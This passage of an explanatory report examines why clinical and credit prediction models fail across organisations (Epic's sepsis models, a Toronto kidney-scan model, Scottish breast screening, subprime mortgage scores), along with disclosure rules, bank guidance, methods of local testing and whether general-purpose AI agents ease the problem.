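Model cards have no section for the label, and this omission matters most for goal mismatches. A developer could complete all nine sections for the health spending algorithm and mention only in passing that it predicted cost. Breaking accuracy down by race, which model cards encourage, would not have helped either. Lu and colleagues point out that such breakdowns don't reveal a biased outcome measure.

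The guidelines also have many more items on how developers built a model than on whether anyone should use it. Lu and colleagues sorted items by stage of a model's life cycle and assigned 104 to development, 14 to the intended use and four to whether acting on the predictions would do any good.

Each template describes only the developer's side. To find differences, the adopter has to fill in the same entries for itself, which some organisations may never have done. A hospital with no agreed definition of sepsis has nothing to compare with Epic's. A careful reader who compared both sets of entries could have spotted the cost label and noticed that Watson for Oncology recommended drugs not approved in China.

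Documentation would not have revealed some other differences, because the listed variables would have been the same. The two Israeli maternity hospitals would each have listed head station, even though their staff used the scale differently. A subprime lender that had stopped interviewing applicants would still have listed FICO scores and loan-to-value ratios. In Scotland, a later upgrade to the mammography machines disrupted the breast screening model, and no document supplied at purchase could have given the date of that upgrade.

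A stated assumption can also go unexamined. The 1997 paper on the pneumonia model stated its assumption about care at home, but readers needed to know how hospitals treated asthma to see where that assumption was wrong.

### The American disclosure rule and its repeal

From January 2025, a US rule called HTI-1 required vendors of hospital software to provide much of this information. The rule is part of a certification programme run by the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), within the federal health department. Certification is voluntary, but more than 96% of hospitals use certified software, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

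The HTI-1 Final Rule required vendors to give users 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool they supplied. According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), these included the tool's output, its intended and out-of-scope uses, its funding, and descriptions of the training and test data, all in plain language. They also covered validation, performance and maintenance. In 2021, none of Epic's briefs named a funder. The rule set no minimum accuracy, so a vendor could comply even if its model performed badly, as long as it disclosed the performance.

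ONC then proposed to scale the programme back. Its proposal, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (HTI-5), would have removed 34 of the programme's 60 criteria and revised seven, including the one that contained the "model card" requirements. According to the law firm Reed Smith, ONC proposed dropping the cards because their clinical utility had not been demonstrated.

The final version, which ONC released on 26 October 2026, removes only 14 criteria, but it still ends the model card requirement. Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* that the rule removes both the duty to display source attributes and the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools. The $1.55 billion in the title is the estimated saving from the whole rule, so it doesn't show what the cards cost. The change takes effect on 28 December.

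Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an essay critical of the decision, sets out both sides. ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, that compliance discouraged investment, and that safety was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal rule against discrimination. Most public comments opposed removal. Some commenters replied that the cards' real readers were the staff who buy software and oversee its safety.

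That reply is a good one for cross-site failure. The nurses who answer alerts don't decide whether the hospital installs the model, so how often they open the card is a poor measure of its value. But the opponents didn't show that any purchasing committee had changed a decision because of a card, and the requirement will have lasted less than two years. It also came too late to help most of the hospitals that installed Epic's first sepsis model.

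Nonalgorithmic notes that many of these tools fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices. A hospital that wants the 31 attributes will have to require them in its purchase contract and ask for them again whenever the vendor updates the model. A large hospital system can probably insist on this, but a small one may have less success and is less likely to have the staff to test the model itself.

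### What regulators expect of banks

American bank regulators put the responsibility on the bank that uses a model. Their main guidance was SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued in April 2011. On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with SR 26-2.

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) recognises goal mismatch more plainly than any of the health care templates. It warns that even a sound model with accurate outputs "can exhibit high model risk if it is misapplied or misused", and that similar models may pose different risks at two banks. It says that development should start from a clear statement of purpose, and that a bank that wants to use a model for another purpose should consider further analysis of the new use and its limitations.

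The regulators accept that a vendor may withhold the code, data or methods behind a model it sells. The bank should still understand the model's design, development data and performance, and either validate the model itself or have an outside party do so. Validation normally comes before first use. If an urgent need makes that impossible, the bank should pay closer attention to the model's limitations and consider controls such as restricting its use. Once the model is in use, the bank should keep comparing predictions with outcomes, and document and justify any changes it makes to fit the model to its own business.

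The 2011 guidance also called for vendors to supply test results and to indicate where using their product might be problematic. SR 26-2 focuses on what the bank should find out, so a bank has less official backing when it asks a reluctant vendor for evidence.

A bank that followed the guidance would have had a good chance of catching the failures in the six-issuer study, because it would have tested Bank 1's model on Bank 3's accounts before cutting anyone's credit limit. But the guidance is not enforceable, and it states that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". Regulators can still act if poor management of models leads a bank to break the law or operate unsafely. A bank that ignores the guidance therefore takes some risk of regulatory action, but mostly after something has gone wrong.

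The guidance is also aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers smaller banks only if they rely heavily on complex models or do business beyond ordinary community banking. This is a sensible way to limit paperwork, but small lenders have the most reason to use a score that someone else built. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin announcing the change, also withdrew separate 1997 guidance on credit scoring models. The new guidance does not cover generative or agentic AI.

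European law is stricter about pooled data. Some banks have permission to use their own estimates of default risk when calculating how much capital they must hold. If such a bank pools data with other banks, Article 179 of the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation requires the pool to be representative of the portfolio for which the bank uses it, and the other banks' rating systems and criteria to be similar to its own.

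The requirement for similar criteria covers differences that a comparison of recorded inputs would miss, such as one lender interviewing doubtful applicants while another does not. Whether supervisors would catch such a difference depends on how closely they examine lending practice as well as data. The article applies only to estimates used for capital, not to every score a lender might buy to screen applicants.

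### Has a document alone stopped a deployment?

Researchers found the problems at Michigan, in Houston and in Scottish breast screening by running the models on records or images. The closest thing to a correction made by reading documentation is UCSF's decision to build an alternative to Epic's model for missed appointments, which had ethnicity and religion among its inputs. A vendor's document can list a model's inputs, and a reader can object to them without testing the model's accuracy, though it is unclear whether UCSF learned of the inputs that way. The team also had to think through how double-booking would affect patients, which they could not have learned from a list of inputs.

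These examples include no clear case of documentation leading an organisation to turn down an unsuitable model, which is only weak evidence that documentation doesn't help. Published cases will tend to miss such decisions, because a committee that reads a brief, sees that the label doesn't fit and declines the model has nothing to publish, whereas a disappointing test on tens of thousands of patients can become a paper. The published cases also don't show how many of the hospitals that installed Epic's first model had studied its brief.

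Medicare, the American federal health insurance programme, is piloting AI in six states to help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. Nonalgorithmic reports that in Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and that the figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. The vendors earn part of their pay from savings on denials. Documentation that disclosed this arrangement could have made a buyer suspicious, but a record of the reviews was needed to show how often people changed the outcome. The gap may partly reflect a system designed to pass doubtful requests to a clinician.

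Some developers' documents do tell adopters to use their own data. Epic's model brief recommends retraining version 2 of its sepsis model locally. Duke's Model Facts label advises hospitals to test its sepsis model on both past and live local data before using it.

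## Which local checks caught the failures?

A hospital can check a model locally by running it on old records, running it silently on live patients, listening to the staff who receive its alerts, or tracking its results after launch. A bank can compare a model's predicted defaults with the actual ones. The table shows how the main problems were discovered, including the failure of a kidney-scan model before its launch at a children's hospital in Toronto and the large number of sepsis alerts that Michigan switched off early in the COVID-19 pandemic.

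| Case | Who found the problem | Check | Had the model affected decisions? | What the check could not show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epic's first sepsis model, Michigan | University researchers | Scores compared with records from 2018 and 2019 | Yes, before the results came out | Sepsis that staff never recognised |
| Same model, Michigan, April 2020 | Nurses | Complaints about alerts | Yes | Whether the extra alerts were wrong |
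| Same model, Houston | Hospital and university researchers | A year of live alerts compared with outcomes | Yes | What would have happened without alerts |
| Epic's second sepsis model, Tufts | Hospital researchers | Silent evaluation | No | How staff would respond to alerts |
| Kidney scans, Toronto | The model's developers | Silent evaluation | No | Whether predictions would improve treatment |
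| Pneumonia X-rays, Mount Sinai and NIH | University researchers | Images from Indiana | No | How much of the drop came from different patients |
| COVID-19 X-rays | University researchers | Images from Spain, and altered images | Rarely, if ever | Shortcuts that work at both sites |
| Mia breast screening, Scotland | Researchers, including one from the vendor | Past screens | No | How human readers would respond to Mia |
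| Six credit card issuers | Researchers using a regulator's data | Each bank's model run on the others' past accounts | No | Which lending practices caused the losses |
| Subprime mortgages | University researchers | Predicted defaults compared with actual ones | Not this model, but lenders relied on similar ones | What loan officers knew but did not record |

Only the Tufts, Toronto and Scottish tests examined a model intended for real use before it affected local patients. Houston's public hospital system switched on Epic's first sepsis model in December 2022, the year after Michigan's researchers published their results.

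The table is a poor guide to which check works best. Apart from the Michigan nurses, the people who found these problems were looking for them, and most were researchers with thousands of records. A team that finds a model working as promised has less reason to write a paper, so published tests probably make failure look more common than it is. But any failure at a small hospital that never tests its model goes unreported.

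### Scoring past records

Testing the model on past patient records is usually the quickest check, because the hospital already knows what happened to those patients. For a sepsis model, analysts choose a period, such as the previous year, and reconstruct the data that would have been available about each patient at each moment. They run the model on that data and use the rest of the record to decide who had sepsis. Then they count how many septic patients the model flagged in time and how many other patients it flagged by mistake.

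The reconstruction is easy to get wrong. Suppose a nurse draws blood at 9:00 and the laboratory reports the result at 10:30. If the database files the result under 9:00, the evaluation gives the model the result 90 minutes before it would have been available on the ward.

Analysts also need a baseline for comparison. In Houston, Ostermayer and colleagues simulated an alert that went off at random. Its specificity was 95.5%, against 95.3% for Epic's model, and about 98% of the patients it didn't flag were free of sepsis, the same as for Epic's model. Any alert that rarely goes off will have similarly high figures when sepsis is rare. But sensitivity within six hours was 14.7% for Epic's model and 1.3% for the random alert, so the model did contain some information about who would become septic.

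### Silent evaluation, and a model that flagged every kidney

In a silent evaluation, staff treat patients as usual while a separate team records the hidden scores and later compares them with what happened.

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model meant to predict from early ultrasound scans which infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by poor drainage, would need surgery. Many cases resolve without treatment, but some infants have an obstruction that requires an operation. Doctors usually repeat the scans every three to six months for several years, and some infants also have painful tests that expose them to radiation.

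The developers had trained the model on 1,643 kidney scans from 294 patients and set a threshold intended to catch 90% of obstructed kidneys. It did well on scans they had held back at random from the same collection. From August to December 2020 they ran it silently on new patients, and it flagged every kidney. The table gives results for the image-only version, except where age and side were added.

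| Version of the model | Tested on | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Held-back scans | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| Original | First silent trial | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| Age and side of the kidney added | First silent trial | 0.51 | 100% | 0% |
| New images re-saved as JPEG files | First silent trial | 0.84 | 99% | 26% |
| Also retrained with scans from the first trial | Second silent trial | 0.92 | 99% | 52% |

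Kwong and colleagues found three differences between the old and new scans. The new patients were younger, averaging 35 weeks instead of 61. More of their obstructed kidneys were on the right (42%, compared with 36%). The new images were also PNG files instead of JPEGs.

The team lists three problems it corrected, but in its experiments almost all of the improvement came from changing the image files. Giving the model each patient's age and the side of the kidney hardly changed the result. Applying the original cropping and brightness adjustments to the new images didn't help either. Accuracy recovered only when the team saved the adjusted images as JPEG files and loaded them again. Re-saving may have changed the range of the pixel values as well as compressing the images, which would help explain why the model had been unable to tell any of the kidneys apart.

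The team retrained the model on the old scans and those from the first silent trial. Good results on scans used for retraining would prove little, so they ran a second silent trial on 711 scans. The model's ranking, measured by AUROC, was slightly better than in the original test, but at its threshold the model still flagged nearly half of the kidneys that had no obstruction, compared with 31% originally.

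These patients apparently came from the hospital that had built the model, so the trial tested it on later patients rather than at another organisation. But a second hospital could easily export its images in a different format too. A test on the original image collection would not have exposed the problem, because all of those files were JPEGs.

Silent evaluation can also help a hospital decide where to use a model. Dutta and colleagues tested Epic's second sepsis model at Mass General Brigham, which had not yet decided whether to launch it. The overall AUROC for Sepsis-3 was 0.89, but 68% of the encounters were emergency visits after which the patient went home, and very few of those patients had sepsis. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75. A hospital that plans to show alerts only for admitted patients should expect an AUROC closer to 0.75.

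The AUROC of individual scores for predicting sepsis within the next eight hours was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. The hospital could reasonably switch on the alerts in one department and leave them off in another.

### How Michigan came to switch off its sepsis alerts

In April 2020, three to four weeks after the University of Michigan's hospital admitted its first COVID-19 patient, nurses reported that Epic's sepsis model was sending too many alerts. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) write in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* that the committee overseeing clinical AI then took the model out of use. They call the alerts spurious and say the pandemic caused them by changing the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. A feverish patient had become much more likely to have a viral infection that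 was not in the model's training data.

In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) tested whether the nurses were right about the number of alerts. They counted alerts at 24 hospitals in four health systems, including Michigan, allowing at most one alert per patient per day. The table compares the weeks starting three weeks before and three weeks after each hospital's first COVID-19 case.

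| Daily figures across the 24 hospitals | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

The share of patients with alerts rose partly because hospitals cancelled planned surgery, which left fewer healthy patients on the wards. If the number of alerts had stayed at 953, the share would still have risen to about 14%. But alerts increased by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%, so the nurses' complaint was justified.

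The count doesn't establish that the extra alerts were wrong. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, and they note that the remaining patients were sicker on average. Even correct alerts can overwhelm a short-staffed hospital. Wong and colleagues also note that many hospitals had designed their response to the alerts for bacterial sepsis, so a correct alert could still have prompted the wrong action for a patient with COVID-19.

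The switch-off seems to have been temporary. According to the 2026 four-system study, Michigan was using version 1 to alert staff before it introduced version 2 in late 2024.

Staff can report a problem before anyone has collected outcomes, but they are much more likely to notice unnecessary alerts than missing ones. In Houston, 3,180 of the 5,433 septic encounters never produced an alert.

Finlayson and colleagues recommend combining staff reports with technical oversight. Staff should flag changes that the IT department may miss, such as new forms or new test-ordering habits. A surgeon's ink marks can affect the accuracy of skin-image models, and probably only someone who works in the clinic would think of that. The IT department should warn the AI committee before it changes anything that feeds a model, and the committee should tell staff what it did about their reports.

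### Monitoring after launch

The share of patients a model flags is the simplest thing to monitor because it requires no diagnoses. The pandemic shows why a hospital should track this share as well as the number of alerts. Suppose a hospital has 200 patients and a 9% alert rate, so it expects 18 alerts a day, give or take about four by chance. The number of patients then falls to 130, and 27 of them trigger alerts. Compared with the usual 18, 27 alerts might seem like normal variation on a bad day. But 130 patients should have triggered only about 12 alerts, so the rate has more than doubled.

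The same method revealed the software upgrade in Scottish breast screening, where Mia's recall rate jumped at one machine after another. The average across all five machines would have risen more gradually, making the change harder to link to the upgrades.

A model can get worse while still flagging the same share of patients, for example by flagging more of the wrong ones. To detect this, the hospital has to wait for outcomes and recalculate sensitivity, positive predictive value and calibration. Dutta and colleagues recalculated the AUROC every week for five and a half months and found no decline, though slow changes may take longer to appear.

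*Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* illustrates what a hospital risks by never repeating the test. A sepsis model trained on intensive care patients from 2008 to 2010 was tested on patients from 2017 to 2019. For every 100 patients, of whom about 11 had sepsis, the model missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than it had in the earlier period. This loss is noticeable but much smaller than the sudden failures in Toronto and Scotland.

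### How banks compare forecasts with outcomes

Federal guidance expects banks to compare predictions with outcomes. To do this, a bank records each borrower's predicted risk when it makes the loan. Once the outcomes are known, it groups the loans by predicted risk or by the year it made them, and compares the expected number of defaults with the actual number. If the difference is larger than chance would explain, the bank looks for a cause, such as a change in the economy or in how it chooses borrowers.

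A lender wouldn't have needed many loans to notice that Rajan and colleagues' model was underpredicting subprime defaults. For 1,000 loans made in 2004, the model would have predicted about 60 defaults, give or take seven or eight by chance, but the lender would have seen 139. Defaults tend to cluster when the economy weakens, so the number can vary more than this calculation allows, but a gap of 79 would still have been hard to attribute to chance.

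Checking a model against local outcomes takes longer at a lender than at a hospital, which learns within days whether a patient developed sepsis. The researchers counted defaults within two years, so a lender using their measure would not have had complete results for its 2004 loans until the end of 2006. By then it would have made two more years of loans, on which the same model's errors were even larger.

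A lender can shorten the wait by checking how many borrowers have missed a payment after six months and comparing this with older loans at the same age. This would reveal a sudden change in borrowers, but it could miss loans that go bad later, for instance when a low introductory interest rate ends.

### Too few local cases

The precision of a local test depends mainly on how many patients had the condition, not on how many patients the hospital treated. The table gives approximate 95% confidence intervals for a sepsis model tested at a hospital where 3% of patients develop sepsis.

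| | 30 septic patients | 300 septic patients |
|---|---|---|
| Patients needed in total | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Interval if the measured sensitivity is 60% | 42% to 75% | 54% to 65% |
| Interval if the measured AUROC is 0.80 | 0.70 to 0.90 | 0.77 to 0.83 |

With 30 cases, the hospital couldn't tell whether its model was fairly weak, like the one Lyons and colleagues found at some of their nine hospitals, or strong, like the one at Emory. With 300 cases, the intervals would be about a third as wide.

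The intervals at Mass General Brigham are also wider when there are fewer cases, although they come from different groups of patients. Dutta and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.87 (interval 0.80 to 0.92) for a group with 30 cases under the Adult Sepsis Event definition, and 0.91 (interval 0.89 to 0.92) for a group with 301 cases under Sepsis-3.

Subgroup results are the least certain because they rest on the fewest cases. The repaired kidney model caught 100% of obstructed kidneys in girls, and Kwong and colleagues report an interval of 100% to 100%. But the second silent trial contained only six such scans. Even if all six were independent, a standard calculation would put the lower end of the interval at about 54%. Kwong and colleagues calculated their interval by resampling the observed cases, and since the model made no errors on those cases, every resample also gave 100%.

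Small samples are still enough to reveal very large failures. If a hospital ran Mia on 100 past screens and it recalled 48 women, the true recall rate would almost certainly be between 38% and 58%, far above the 5% that the Scottish service recalled. The hospital could run this check without knowing who had cancer. Likewise, a few dozen healthy kidneys would have been enough to show that the Toronto model flagged everything.

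### Labels that depend on staff noticing the disease

A hospital's records can't show which patients had sepsis that nobody recognised. Karandeep Singh explained in an account from the University of Michigan that Epic had dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The first model therefore learned to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis, and, as Singh said, "clinicians miss sepsis". A hospital that tests a model using a similar label will have the same problem.

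Suppose 100 patients have sepsis but staff recognise only 80 of them, so the records label the other 20 as free of sepsis. Two models each flag 60 of the 80 recognised patients. Of the other 20, the first model flags none and the second flags 15.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Measured sensitivity | 75% | 75% |
| True sensitivity | 60% | 75% |
| Septic patients counted as false alarms | 0 | 15 |

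The second model is more useful, because it finds patients whom staff would have missed, but the test makes it look worse.

Experienced clinicians can find some of the cases that staff missed by reading the full records of some patients whom the model flagged but the label did not. Dutta and colleagues reviewed 35 randomly chosen records to confirm that their computer queries and definitions worked. That is a sensible way to catch programming mistakes, but 35 records are too few to estimate how often staff miss a condition that affects 3% of patients.

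When a test discards scores recorded after staff first suspected sepsis, the result depends on which action is treated as the first sign of suspicion. At Mass General Brigham, discarding scores recorded after the first blood culture or antibiotic order did not lower the AUROC for Sepsis-3. Discarding scores recorded after the first order for lactic acid, a blood test often used when doctors suspect sepsis, lowered it from 0.89 to 0.75. This restriction may also have changed which patients were compared, since a separate measure of the model's precision rose.

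### Alerts that change the outcomes

Once staff can see the alerts, the hospital can no longer observe what would have happened without them. Ostermayer and colleagues acknowledge that in Houston, as in the four-system test, alerts may have prompted some of the orders that helped label patients as septic, which would make the model look more accurate.

Successful treatment can make a model look less accurate than it is. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 20 of whom would develop sepsis without early treatment. Doctors treat all 20, and eight recover before any organ fails, so they never meet the definition of sepsis. The positive predictive value falls from 20% to 12%, even though the alerts worked as intended. A monitoring team that saw only these figures might conclude that the model had deteriorated and retrain it on records in which the eight successes appear as false alarms.

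Banks face a similar problem when they act on a score. A bank that cuts a customer's credit limit because of a high risk score will never learn how much that customer would have borrowed before defaulting.

A silent evaluation avoids this bias, but only until launch. After that, the hospital could show the alerts for a random half of patients and compare the two groups, as MetroHealth did with phone calls to patients likely to miss appointments. This would also test whether the alerts help anyone, which is the more important question. But it requires many patients, and some doctors may object to hiding the alerts for half of them.

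### How many hospitals test their models

*New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools* (McDill, 2025) describes a study by Paige Nong and colleagues of 2,425 American hospitals that answered the American Hospital Association's 2023 survey. About 65% used predictive models. Of those, 61% had evaluated their models for accuracy, and 44% had evaluated them for bias, that is, whether they worked equally well for different groups of patients.

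The 61% appears to count only hospitals that had evaluated most or all of their models on their own or their health system's data. In the 2024 survey, 71% of hospitals with predictive models said they had evaluated most or all of them for accuracy this way, and another 11% had evaluated a few or some. For bias, the figures were 57% and 17%. The next table shows which kinds of hospital had evaluated most or all of their models in 2024.

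| Hospitals with predictive models | Accuracy | Bias | Results after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Independent | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Critical access (small and mostly remote) | 59% | 47% | 47% |
| Not critical access | 74% | 60% | 61% |

The gap between independent hospitals and those in systems had grown. In 2023, 44% of independent hospitals and 66% of hospitals in systems had tested most or all of their models for accuracy.

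Hospitals that built their own models were more likely to test them than hospitals that bought models from their records vendor, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. Yet bought models have more need of testing for cross-site failures, because they were developed elsewhere. Vendors' models are also common. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that 69% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2025, and that 74% of those had at least some models from their records vendor.

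The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* lists several reasons Nong's team suggested for why hospitals skip testing. They include cost, a shortage of technical staff, no financial reward, and a belief that no one requires it. The survey can't show which of these matters most.

It probably also overstates how much careful testing hospitals do. Hospitals report their own testing, and a "yes" could mean a silent evaluation of 200,000 encounters or a quick look at a vendor's report. The question also lets a hospital count a test on data from its wider health system, so a small hospital in a large system could answer "yes" even if nobody had examined the results for its own patients.

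### What the health sector's guidance asks for

In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, whose members include health systems and technology companies, published joint guidance on using AI. *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026), a summary in the medical journal JAMA, recommends testing on local data and regular audits for bias. It also advises hospitals to ask vendors for model cards and data on bias. From 28 December, vendors will no longer have a federal duty to supply the cards.

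According to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI and Joint Commission release guiding document for health systems using AI*, hospitals should ask vendors how they validated a product and whether they can validate it locally. Hospitals should also name someone responsible for monitoring and match the amount of monitoring to the risk. A hospital may build its own monitoring system or pay a vendor to do it.

CHAI says local validation may be "flexibly interpreted" to suit an organisation's circumstances. This allows a hospital with no data analysts to use the guidance. But the statement sets no minimum number of cases and does not stop a hospital from relying on the company that sold it the model, which has an interest in a good result.

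The Joint Commission followed with a certificate for responsible use of AI in June 2026. Digital Health Insights' *Joint Commission launches responsible AI use certification* (2026) reports that it is voluntary and that critical access hospitals can apply. The law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman notes that the programme assesses an organisation's governance, not individual products. A patient at a certified hospital can infer that someone is responsible for checking the sepsis model, but not that the model works there.

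### Can a small hospital afford to keep testing?

The failures in Toronto, Scotland and Michigan all followed a change that came after the model was built or first tested, so a single test before purchase is not enough. But a small hospital may be unable to repeat a full test every year. The two critical access hospitals in the Mass General Brigham study had 102 sepsis cases between them in five and a half months. At that rate, one such hospital would need nearly three years to collect 300 cases, by which time the vendor might have replaced the model.

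In the four-system test of Epic's second sepsis model, Wong and colleagues analysed each site's records separately and pooled only the results, so no patient data left any site. A group of small hospitals could do the same if someone supplied the code and paid for an analyst. The pooled result would be precise, but it could hide a failure at one hospital, so each hospital would still have to check its own results.

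Some local checks need few resources. A small hospital can confirm that each input reaches the model in the right units, track the share of patients flagged, and have a doctor read a few dozen records each quarter. These checks would have caught the failures in Toronto and Scotland, but they would probably miss a decline as small as the one in the ageing intensive care model. The hospital can save the larger test for when something changes, such as a new laboratory instrument, an update to the model or a different definition of the disease.

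A hospital that can't manage even this may do better to leave the alerts off. In their 2021 study of alert volumes, Wong and colleagues wrote that research had not shown that sepsis early warning systems reliably improve patients' outcomes. A hospital that declines an untested model therefore gives up an uncertain benefit and spares its nurses a workload it hasn't measured.

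## Do general-purpose agents have the same problem?

A small hospital can rarely gather enough cases to refit a sepsis model, and a new lender may have no past loans. A general-purpose agent seems to avoid this difficulty, because the organisation gives it written instructions instead of fitting it to records. Such an agent combines a language model, trained on a huge collection of text, with software that lets the model use tools. The software passes the instructions to the model along with each request. The model replies with text or a command, such as one to look up a customer's booking. The software runs the command and returns the result to the model, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished.

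One airline might instruct its agent to refund passengers whose flights were at least three hours late, while another could use the same model and write "four hours". Neither has to label thousands of past refunds. The agent can also read the airline's manuals during a conversation and pay the refund itself, whereas a sepsis model only produces a score.

### Where the earlier causes could reappear

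| Cause of failure | Predictive model | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Records have different meanings | Midwives use the same scale differently | "PT" means physical therapy in one department's notes and a clotting test in another's |
| Records are stored differently | The model looks for a laboratory code that the hospital doesn't use | Two systems hold different addresses for the same customer |
| The organisation wants another outcome | The label is health spending, but the hospital wants to find need | The instructions ask for quick replies, but the company wants problems solved |
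| The organisation weighs errors differently | The alert threshold suits another hospital | The instructions don't state when to consult a person before paying |
| The organisation takes a different action | A clinic double-books patients instead of phoning them | The agent can close an account that staff would first discuss with the customer |

The first two rows correspond to distribution shift and the others to goal mismatch. Agents also have a difficulty that a sepsis score doesn't, because they use tools. *AI Agent Systems* (2026), a survey, points out that an agent's update may succeed in a company's customer database and then fail in its ticketing system, leaving the two with conflicting records. An agent that handles this at one company may not handle it with another company's software.

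### The case that agents lessen the problem

A hospital that switches to a different definition of sepsis can update an agent's instructions the same afternoon, without collecting outcomes and retraining a model.

Broad training should help with differences in the data too. A model that has learned from many styles of clinical note has probably encountered the second hospital's abbreviations. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023) cites research from 2022 in which GPT-3, an early general model, matched or beat smaller models on a few clinical tasks, including working out acronyms. Unlike a logistic regression, an agent can also look up an unfamiliar code or ask staff what it means.

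The best evidence from real use comes from Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studies Penda's AI Consult tool, which checks a clinician's notes during a visit and warns of possible errors. The tool used OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-4o without retraining. Penda adapted it with a prompt that described its clinics, summarised Kenyan guidelines and gave examples of when to issue each kind of warning. Clinicians had to acknowledge a red warning but could ignore a yellow one.

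Penda also set its alert thresholds in words. In early tests, the tool issued too many red warnings about gaps in patients' histories. The gaps were real, but filling them all would have required clinicians to change their note-taking too drastically, so Penda made the rule more lenient. It kept red warnings for missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse.

The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Independent physicians who reviewed visit records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. That is roughly one diagnostic error avoided for every 18 visits and one treatment error for every 14. Patients' reports showed no clear benefit. Of those treated with the tool's help, 3.8% said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

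This is good evidence that a clinic can make a general model useful without refitting it, but weaker evidence about the value of the local material, because the study compared the tool with no tool, not with the same tool on a generic prompt. Some of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI. AI Consult only gave advice, so it was not a full agent. Writing the prompt also took Penda many rounds of testing with its staff.

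Instructions can also change how a model weighs evidence. Weller and Barkett (2026), in *Whose Alignment?*, gave ten language models 1,000 cases that the European Court of Human Rights had decided under Article 6, the right to a fair trial. They described each case by 45 yes-or-no features, such as whether there had been a long delay. They then fitted one logistic regression to the court's decisions and another to each model's decisions, and compared the two sets of weights:

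cosine similarity = sum of (court's weight × model's weight) / (length of court's weights × length of model's weights)

The length of a set of weights is the square root of the sum of their squares. The result is 1 if the model weighs the features in the same proportions as the court, 0 if the two sets of weights are unrelated, and negative if they tend to conflict.

Without guidance, the models' scores ranged from −0.21 to 0.84. When Weller and Barkett told them which features the court treated as strong or weak, GPT-5.4-nano rose from −0.21 to about 0.70 and Claude Haiku 4.5 from −0.06 to about 0.63. Two others that started near zero, Mistral Large and DeepSeek-v3.2, showed no significant gain. The guidance came from the regression on the court's past decisions, so an organisation that wants to guide a model this way may still need a large set of its own records.

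### Predicting outcomes from one hospital's notes

Broad training was a poor substitute for local outcome data in a test at NYU Langone Health, a hospital system in New York. *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested how well general language models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, predicted five outcomes from doctors' notes without extra training for the tasks. Their best AUROC for predicting death in hospital was 0.94, but results on the other four tasks ranged from 0.37 to 0.72.

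The team also trained its own model, Lang1, on a mixture of NYU's notes and web text. The version in the table has one billion parameters, compared with DeepSeek R1's 671 billion. Fine-tuning here means further training on notes labelled with the outcome.

| Outcome | Lang1's AUROC before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning on that outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| Death in hospital | 0.56 | 0.96 |
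| Length of stay | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| Burden of chronic illness | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| Refusal of an insurance claim | 0.43 | 0.87 |

Before fine-tuning, Lang1 performed close to chance on every task, even though it had trained on billions of words from the same hospitals. Exposure to local abbreviations and writing habits was not enough, and the model needed examples that linked notes to outcomes. Such examples may matter most for insurance claims, because general medical text is unlikely to show which claims a particular hospital's insurers will refuse.

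After fine-tuning, Lang1 beat the best general model without extra training by 0.02 for deaths and 0.24 for insurance claims. GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 are now old, and newer models may narrow these gaps.

Jiang and colleagues also tested readmission predictions on records from a Boston hospital. Lang1 reached an AUROC of 0.66 there after fine-tuning on NYU's records and 0.68 after fine-tuning on Boston's. Both scores are well below the 0.77 at NYU. Since fine-tuning on local records helped so little, most of the drop probably came from Boston's patients or notes being harder to predict from, and little of it from moving the model between hospitals.

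Llama 3.2 1B, a small general model, did better in Boston when trained on NYU's records than when trained on Boston's own (0.61 against 0.58), because NYU had many more records. When the team cut the NYU set to the size of Boston's, the two gave similar results. The Israeli caesarean model seems to have benefited from a larger training set in the same way.

A hospital's agent could run the hospital's existing sepsis model as a tool instead of predicting outcomes itself, but it would then inherit any errors that model makes because it was trained at another hospital.

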